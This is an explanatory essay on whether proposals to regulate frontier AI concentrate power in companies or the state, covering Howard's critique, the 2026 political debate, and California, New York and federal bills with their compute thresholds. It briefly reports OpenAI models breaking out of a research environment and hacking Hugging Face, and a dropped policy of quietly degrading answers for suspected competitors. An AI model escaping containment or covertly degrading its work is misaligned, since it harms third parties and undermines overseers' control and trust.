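# How AI safety advocates answer the charge that their proposals concentrate power

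## What does the charge say, and who makes it?

Since 2023 a loose group of researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies has asked governments to regulate the most capable AI models. Their proposals range from requiring companies to publish safety plans to banning the training or release of a powerful model without prior permission. They fear that such a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could pursue goals nobody intended. Their critics reply that these rules would concentrate power over an important technology in a few companies, the state, or both. Open-source programmers, academic philosophers, venture capitalists and the vice-president of the United States, who agree on little else, have all made this charge.

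A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company or other body that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *model weights* are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, study its internal workings, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. ChatGPT users can do none of this, because they only send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back.

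Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Many writers call these models "open source". Townhall (2026), a conservative commentary site, uses that term for models whose code, weights or other core parts outsiders may inspect, modify and build on. A developer cannot take back such a release because other people already have copies.

Lawmakers also need a way to define which models a rule covers. A common way is to set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies, such as 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months, so a small company or a university department does not cross it by accident. Compute thresholds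 are also practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

The label "safety advocate" covers anyone who backs rules aimed at frontier models, including people with very different stakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. (Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, adds that a recent California law has made the joke less true.) Russell does not sell a frontier model, but Dario Amodei, who called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, is chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google endorsed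 his call, as NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* records. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year as it prepared to list its shares. A rule that hampered Anthropic's rivals would be worth a great deal to the company. Critics can therefore reasonably start by suspecting self-interest, though that suspicion does not settle what any particular rule would do.

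### Howard's argument

The most complete version of the charge dates from the summer of 2023. That May, a group of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the executives who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations they favoured would "further cement their power". Six weeks later, Jeremy Howard developed this into a full argument. He co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free and has long championed open access, so he was also defending a cause of his own. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, looked for weaknesses in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July white paper that proposed safety standards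 for frontier models and raised the possibility of licences. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped him strengthen the critique.

Howard concedes more to advocates of licensing than most critics do. He thinks that if AI levels off as a useful but ordinary technology, licensing would bring some needless rules and some favours to incumbents, which society could tolerate. His objection applies if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, as the advocates themselves assume. He argues that control of the technology would then be more dangerous as well.

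From there he reasons roughly as follows. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can make one that is useless for blackmail but still good for everything else. A regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only to a narrow service built on it. But people inside the company still have the whole model. They can *fine-tune* it (train it further on data of their choosing), examine and alter its weights, and use it to build its successor, so their lead over everybody else grows with each generation. If most people also come to get their information through the service, its owners can shape what those people believe.

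Licensing then preserves this arrangement, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. Howard expects incumbents to win influence over the board that grants permission. Even if they didn't, he thinks the unelected board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Enforcement is the last step. Weights are just numbers, and a thief, a blackmailer or a bribed employee can copy them for almost nothing. Howard argues that limits on computation are also hard to enforce, because the chips that train models also run video games, and volunteers can pool them over the internet, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@home. An effective regime would have to monitor chips everywhere, including in people's homes. Shavit, who had studied ways of monitoring AI chips, had called policing personal computers ethically unacceptable.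 Howard agrees, but concludes that the regime could not work without it. He argues that the result would be a society of "haves" and "have-nots", and doubts that it could be undone without violence, or perhaps at all.

He would regulate risky uses of AI instead of the training of models, and hold people liable for the harm they do with those models. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would secure equipment that could be misused, such as benchtop DNA printers that could produce a pathogen. He also wants support for open models, because he thinks most people are decent and that many defenders with strong tools will find threats faster than a few employees can.

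Howard's argument requires theft to be easy, so that control fails, and full access to stay rare, so that power concentrates. These conditions are in tension. His own list of "haves" includes governments, large companies, organised crime and anyone who finds a stolen copy on the darknet, which is not a small group. A narrower but still uncomfortable claim survives, that licensing would give access first to the wealthy and to people willing to steal, and last to the law-abiding public.

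Howard's case for regulating the use of AI models but not their development rests on the premise that a model can do no harm until someone uses it. In July 2026, as Kahn recounts, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Howard replied that OpenAI was using the models when it tested them, rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's own laboratory, which is most of what his opponents were asking for.

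### Three charges under one name

Howard makes three separate complaints, and later critics tend to shift between them without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because a reply that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

The market charge is that rules shield large firms from competitors. A safety team or a legal department costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large firm, and the start-up has far less money. Waiting for permission also hurts a challenger more than a company whose products are already on sale. The charge includes *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry comes to shape its rules to its own advantage. The market charge is the easiest of the complaints to check, since it concerns who pays, who is exempt and who enters the market afterwards.

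The state charge is that safety proposals would give government too much power. An authority that can block a dangerous model can also block one that officials find inconvenient, and the monitoring that catches unlicensed training also lets officials see much else. Exempting small companies doesn't address this worry and might make it worse, because a government can more easily pressure an industry of four or five licensed firms.

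The access charge is that restriction leaves the public without the capability itself. It would hold even if frontier companies competed fiercely and the government behaved impeccably, because no customer would have the weights, however many companies sold restricted services. Townhall argues that open release depends on having no central gatekeeper, so a law requiring one would make open-source development "effectively impossible". That is right about a licence that an authority can refuse. It is much less convincing about a rule that only requires developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, since they can do both and still post the weights online.

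The remedies also conflict. A strong competition authority is a natural answer to the market charge, but it enlarges the state. Someone who worries mainly about access may be content with a big government programme that trains open models, which would alarm someone who worries mainly about government.

### The charge in 2026

Andy Konwinski put the most emphasis on access to frontier models. He co-founded the search company Perplexity and Databricks, which sells companies tools to build and run their own AI, so outside access to these models serves his business interests as well as his principles. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepted that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralise access is understandable. But he objected that a few private companies now decide who may do research on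 the best models, which he called a "permissioned frontier". His example was a policy under which Anthropic could quietly degrade its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski objected to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

No law required that policy. Konwinski says little about regulation in the rest of the essay, and instead blames the incentives of a few organisations and the cost of training, which he estimates at billions of dollars (Howard's 2023 estimate was about $100 million). His evidence therefore supports a worry about concentration better than a case against rules. He asks for a publicly and philanthropically funded "research commons" with frontier-scale computing, which he is helping to organise.

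In August the argument moved to the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts include David Sacks. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Kahn reports nothing that would corroborate Baker's claim. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Baker then withdrew it and made a more general claim that combines the market and state charges, saying that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few companies and elected politicians. Baker has a stake in the debate as an investor in a growing industry, and he had also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres.

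Sacks, a venture capitalist who had served as Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He wrote that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that the delays would give China an advantage. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that his critics offered "a false choice".

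Baker, trying to show that Amodei had lost the argument, pointed out that most of the leading AI laboratories had signed an open letter against severe restrictions on frontier models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had written the letter, and Xataka names Anthropic and Amazon as exceptions among the laboratories. The signatures are hard to reconcile with the theory of capture, which holds that strict rules benefit incumbents. The laboratories' heads became more open to a slowdown a month later, so the point applies less to the autumn's proposals, but it suggests that in August the accusation fitted one company better than the whole industry.

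JD Vance took up all three charges within a few days in September. He had already made the market charge in Paris in February 2025, when he told political leaders that the loudest demands for regulation often come from those who already hold the advantage. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI speech literally*, a partisan commentary, quotes that passage approvingly. In September he told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). He named no company and did not explain what it stood to gain, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted. He was more specific in an interview with the New York Post, where he asked whether the companies wanted rules that would protect them from antitrust law or set up something like a cartel, according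 to Arvinte's Romanian-language *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea* (2026). This concern is concrete and serious, because competition law ordinarily forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down together.

Then, on *All-In*, Vance mocked developers who announce that they have built Frankenstein and ask for "a one-world governance structure" to contain it. He said that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. He also complained that businesses were desperate for tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and were "being denied access". But he said everyone he knew thought Amodei was earnest, and NDTV quotes him as saying that Amodei's campaign was "not about regulatory capture". Vance dropped the accusation of bad faith that Sacks had made against Amodei a month before, but kept the rest of the charge. The rest does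 not depend on bad faith, since a rule can entrench a company even if its chief executive sincerely wants to be restrained.

Vance's own position is mixed. He was a venture capitalist before he entered politics, and GZERO Media described him in 2024 as having strong ties to Silicon Valley while being fiercely critical of Big Tech. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads his half-sceptical stance as a model for Republicans looking beyond Trump. Vance also belongs to an administration that wants discretion for itself, and a critic who fears the state has little reason to find that more reassuring than a statute. Sunil quotes Trump writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and boasting that he had stopped AI people from doing bad things.

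Joe Lonsdale has the oddest interest of the five. He co-founded Palantir, which sells software to governments, runs the investment firm 8VC, and holds a stake in Anthropic that he says he is proud of. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin in late September, he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned against "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He was objecting to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale would profit if those rules did shield Anthropic from competition, which makes him a somewhat more credible critic than a rival would be. But 8VC also backs many smaller technology companies, which might have to follow whatever rules the large ones negotiate.

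Safety advocates reply that their rules cover only a handful of developers, and that AI would concentrate power even without regulation. They argue that the spread of dangerous capabilities would be worse than concentrated control, and that AI may help attackers more than defenders. They say they accept most open-weight releases, but that having many competing developers would not protect anyone from misaligned AI. They also argue that regulation checks powerful companies more than it entrenches them. They point to aviation, medicines and nuclear power as evidence that licensing can work, and say that law can limit the state's new powers. They warn that refusing civilian rules now invites harsher state control later. Finally, they argue that people can recover from concentrated power but not from extinction.

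## What have safety advocates proposed, from licensing in 2023 to testing in 2026?

Howard's argument applies most directly to licensing, but most of the laws advocates have since won don't require licenses. California and New York make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state lets officials block a release. In 2026 some advocates again asked for officials to have that power, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the most advanced systems.

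### Licences and standards in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below that level. OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need a licence and one of those best able to get it.

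In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard attacked, set out a fuller scheme. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. They gave three reasons to treat frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training without anyone expecting or noticing them. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. And models can spread quickly, which lets the people who obtain them get round the safeguards.

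"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed a process for writing safety standards, along with registration, disclosure and whistleblower protection so that regulators would know what developers were building. It also called for a way to make companies comply, and left several options open. Companies could volunteer for certification, though the paper argued this would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could find and punish those who broke the standards. Or the government could license the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development too.

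A supervisor, unlike a licensing body, acts after a company has broken a rule, so a newcomer can start work without permission. Howard's objection to an unelected board therefore applies mainly to licensing.

Some of the suggested standards would still have given officials a lot of influence. Developers would have had to assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and base the decision to release it on the results, which could mean not releasing it. The proposal also mentioned stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, and a regulator who enforced that would control how fast the whole field advanced.

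Anderljung and colleagues also admitted that their definition of a frontier model, which was based on what a model *could* do, was too imprecise for a law. They suggested training computation as a first approximation. People who fear official discretion have a fair complaint, because a licensing board set up in 2023 would have had to decide which models were too dangerous while the people proposing it were still unsure how to define them.

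### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed binding duties on AI developers without requiring a licence. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, such as mass casualties, and let the state's Attorney General sue those who broke the rules.

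Under this arrangement the developer would have assessed its own model, and a court might have reviewed the developer's conduct later. The charge of concentrating power in the state is weaker here, because the developer would not have needed government approval. The charge of restricting access is harder to dismiss. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a company would still have had to consider what others might do with its weights before publishing them.

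OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained some amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing. The first objection runs against the market charge, because Newsom faulted the bill for leaving small developers alone, which is what critics worried about market power want.

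### Disclosure laws in 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it that September.

SB 53 puts its main duties on *large frontier developers*, companies that pass the same 10^26 threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the company must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must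 report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report wrongdoing.

SB 53 sets no standard for how good a plan has to be, so a developer can comply with a weak plan if it publishes the plan and follows it. The law gives no one the power to block a model. Open-weight release remains legal, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy, and requires only a published report at that point. SB 53 also makes a small attempt to address the criticism about access by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, if legislators provide the money.

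Even this bill shrank on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made to an earlier draft "to address opposition concerns". They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- excluded models below the compute threshold;
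- removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and told the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature instead;
- narrowed several definitions, and exempted some risks, including those from information that is already public and from lawful federal activity;
- limited the full safety plan to large developers, simplified the disclosures, and gave smaller ones a less demanding report;
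- restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves; and
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, with confidential summaries going to the state.

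A few of these changes answer the charge. The higher revenue threshold and the lighter duties for smaller companies address the complaint that rules protect incumbents. Removing the Attorney General's power to change the law's scope addresses the complaint about official discretion. But most of the other changes mainly help the largest developers. Smaller fines, no audits and confidential internal assessments reduce outside scrutiny of the companies that critics say already have too much power.

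The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The campaign groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and its supporters included labour organisations and Anthropic.

New York followed a similar course with its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The final law kept some stricter rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

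### The return to binding rules

Illinois legislators went further in the first half of 2026. Their SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires audits, which California had dropped. Auditors can expose a company that ignores its own safety plan but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that it was "time to go beyond transparency". His main evidence was his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work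 for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

For a company with a frontier model, compulsory testing backed by a power to block is close to a licence. However, the company can go ahead unless the government objects, rather than having to wait for consent. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This partly answers the charge that such proposals concentrate power in the state.

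His proposal does less about access. A regulator can withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not one whose weights are public, so a cautious regulator has to settle every doubt about an open-weight model before its release. The same test would therefore delay open-weight models more than Anthropic's.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection with a role for independent verifiers, and would have suspended state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers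 of advanced AI. On 23 July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety plan, as in California, but the plan would have to meet federal minimum requirements. They would also undergo a compliance audit every year. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*. This organisation could see a company's unredacted records at any time, and would assess whether the company had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh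 them.

The bill therefore licenses the verifiers who inspect AI models, rather than the models. That removes the board Howard feared but creates another risk of capture, because developers choose their own verifiers. To guard against this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and would require it to revoke the licence of any that lost that independence. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

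The bill's text is also relevant to the other charges. Officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to smaller firms. The bill lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment and report, but developers would not need permission to publish.

The charge of concentrating power in the state applies most clearly to the emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary finding, but it would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the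 order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. These limits are real, but a company that missed its release date by 45 days might have lost a lot of money before any judge heard the case.

Safety groups welcomed the bill with reservations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, titled its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the institute did not want Congress to override state laws before the federal replacements were ready. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office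 named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this provision.

The sponsors have since split over that clause. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She also wants audits and disclosure for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

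At the start of December 2026, the revised version still had no published text. The original had gone to two House committees in July, and the September record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after that. If Trahan's bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and she would have to introduce it again. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

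The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. As drafted, the bill would give the state a strong new power but would probably not cover the breach that prompted it.

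Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest. In September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presented their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which directs the charge of concentrated power at the companies. The bill, summarized in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face 20 years in prison if they are individuals, or dissolution if they are companies.

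The ban itself would apply to everyone, so no company could use it to shut out rivals. But the pause would keep today's leaders in front while it lasted, and the agency's review process afterwards might work much like a licence. The charge that the proposal concentrates power in the state is stronger still. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An official who read this definition strictly might apply it to models already on sale.

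Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the plan on 3 September, so the final wording could be narrower. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the plan's level of support as unclear. Like Trahan's bill, it would have to start again in January if this Congress does not pass it.

### Why did advocates settle for disclosure in 2025?

One possible explanation is that advocates came to accept the charge, at least in part. The changes to SB 53 give this some support, since a few of them protect smaller firms and limit official discretion. But legislators made the changes to win over business groups, and most of the changes reduced the burden on the largest companies. Amodei also doesn't cite concentrated power when he explains why Anthropic preferred transparency in those years. He worried that rules written too early would impose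 pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. If he had come to believe that a power to block models was itself dangerous, he would have had to explain why he wanted one in 2026, but the only change he cited was in the evidence of risk.

There is stronger evidence that advocates turned to milder measures out of political necessity. SB 1047 had failed in 2024. In May 2025 Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Republicans in Congress were pushing for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the idea. The Trump administration opposed even a transparency bill much like California's, telling Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's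 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Amodei says the milder measures "felt like all that was possible".

Despite the politics, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in autumn 2025 that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Advocates who wanted binding rules that year therefore had a bill to support, though it had little hope of passing.

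The remaining explanation is that nobody yet knew enough to write precise rules. Amodei gives this reason too, though he wrote a year later and may have been presenting a defeat in a better light. But advocates had said similar things before. The 2023 white paper had conceded that its own definition was too loose for a law. In July 2025 Anthropic presented transparency as an interim step while researchers and governments agreed on standards and tests. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, it compared the bill's disclosure rules favourably with the previous year's prescriptive technical mandates. However, Anthropic had judged SB 1047 worth having in 2024, when there was even less evidence, which counts against this explanation.

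The last two explanations probably worked together. Uncertainty about the risks made it respectable to ask for disclosure, and politics explains why even the disclosure rules were so weak, since the evidence didn't require legislators to cut the fines or remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. The charge that these proposals concentrate power seems to have had the least influence, which is why the critics who make it now face many of the same proposals again, with more procedural limits on the officials who would carry them out.

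## How many developers do frontier rules cover?

Advocates usually answer the charge that their rules concentrate market power by saying that the rules reach few companies. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, cosponsor Representative Scott Franklin of Florida said it focused only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and left start-ups alone, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. If he is right, the rules can't do much to keep newcomers out, because newcomers would pay nothing to comply. He is probably right about the heaviest American duties today, but the European law reaches further, and the lighter American duties will reach more companies each year unless the thresholds change.

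### The thresholds and the companies over them

The table compares the tests that the main laws and bills use to decide which developers they cover. The lists of covered companies are estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

| Rule | Test | Companies over the line in late 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | A model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train | No publicly known model at the time of the veto |
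| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026), lighter duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| SB 53, full duties | The same, plus over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | The same five |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Close to SB 53's. The June 2025 version looked at spending instead: over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million on all of them | The same five |
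| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or one that regulators designate | About a dozen developers worldwide by mid-2025, though some may not sell in Europe |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill), basic duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The same five |
| FRONTIER Act, safety plan and audit | The same, plus over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | The same five |
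| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | The same, plus over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly, xAI probably |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds are totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliates, and a company must meet both to enter a tier. The middle tier's revenue threshold works out to less than $17 million a year, which is so low that the spending threshold almost entirely determines which companies enter that tier.

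In mid-2025, when the draft of SB 53 still set its revenue threshold at $100 million, one of the bill's supporters could name only two companies publicly known to meet both the revenue and compute thresholds, OpenAI and xAI. At around the same time, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how companies train AI models, estimated that xAI and Anthropic had passed the compute threshold. It put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it called speculative. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25.

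Epoch AI had to infer many of these figures from the models' scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose training computation it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put GPT-4.5 on either side of the threshold. Each developer knows its own figure, so the law can still be applied, but outsiders can't easily check a claim about how many companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act would help a little. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department, which would keep a public list of them.

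Counting the companies covered in late 2026 takes some inference. Epoch AI estimates that Google had already trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that Meta was training one of about the same size. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, and a company keeping that pace doubles its computation in under six months. So Google, Meta and OpenAI have very probably joined xAI and Anthropic above 10^26. All five should pass California's revenue test, xAI with the help of revenue from X, the social network it merged with in 2025. Epoch AI also lists Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance among the companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. Their revenue is far above $500 million, so any of them would have the full duties after training one such model. A fair estimate is five to eight companies, which most people would accept as a handful.

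More developers exceed the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the other developers include France's Mistral, the American start-up Inflection, China's Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold. Some of these developers may have no obligations under the EU rules because they don't offer their models in Europe. Mistral does, and the EU's test has no minimum revenue that would exempt it. Critics who make the market charge have in mind young companies like Mistral that are trying to catch up with Google.

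### Why the count will grow

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and developers buy more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models above several thresholds will grow. Kumar and Manning wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose staff helped write the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, so the forecast does not come from opponents of such rules.

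They began with the total computation that the industry spends on AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the way the industry had divided it from 2017 to 2023. (In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of it.) Finally, they ran the calculation a thousand times with different assumptions and counted the models over each line. These are their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets:

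| Threshold | Models by end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used another method and reached a similar figure, about 30 models over 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its middle scenario projects 235 by 2030. That projection falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads across many developers.

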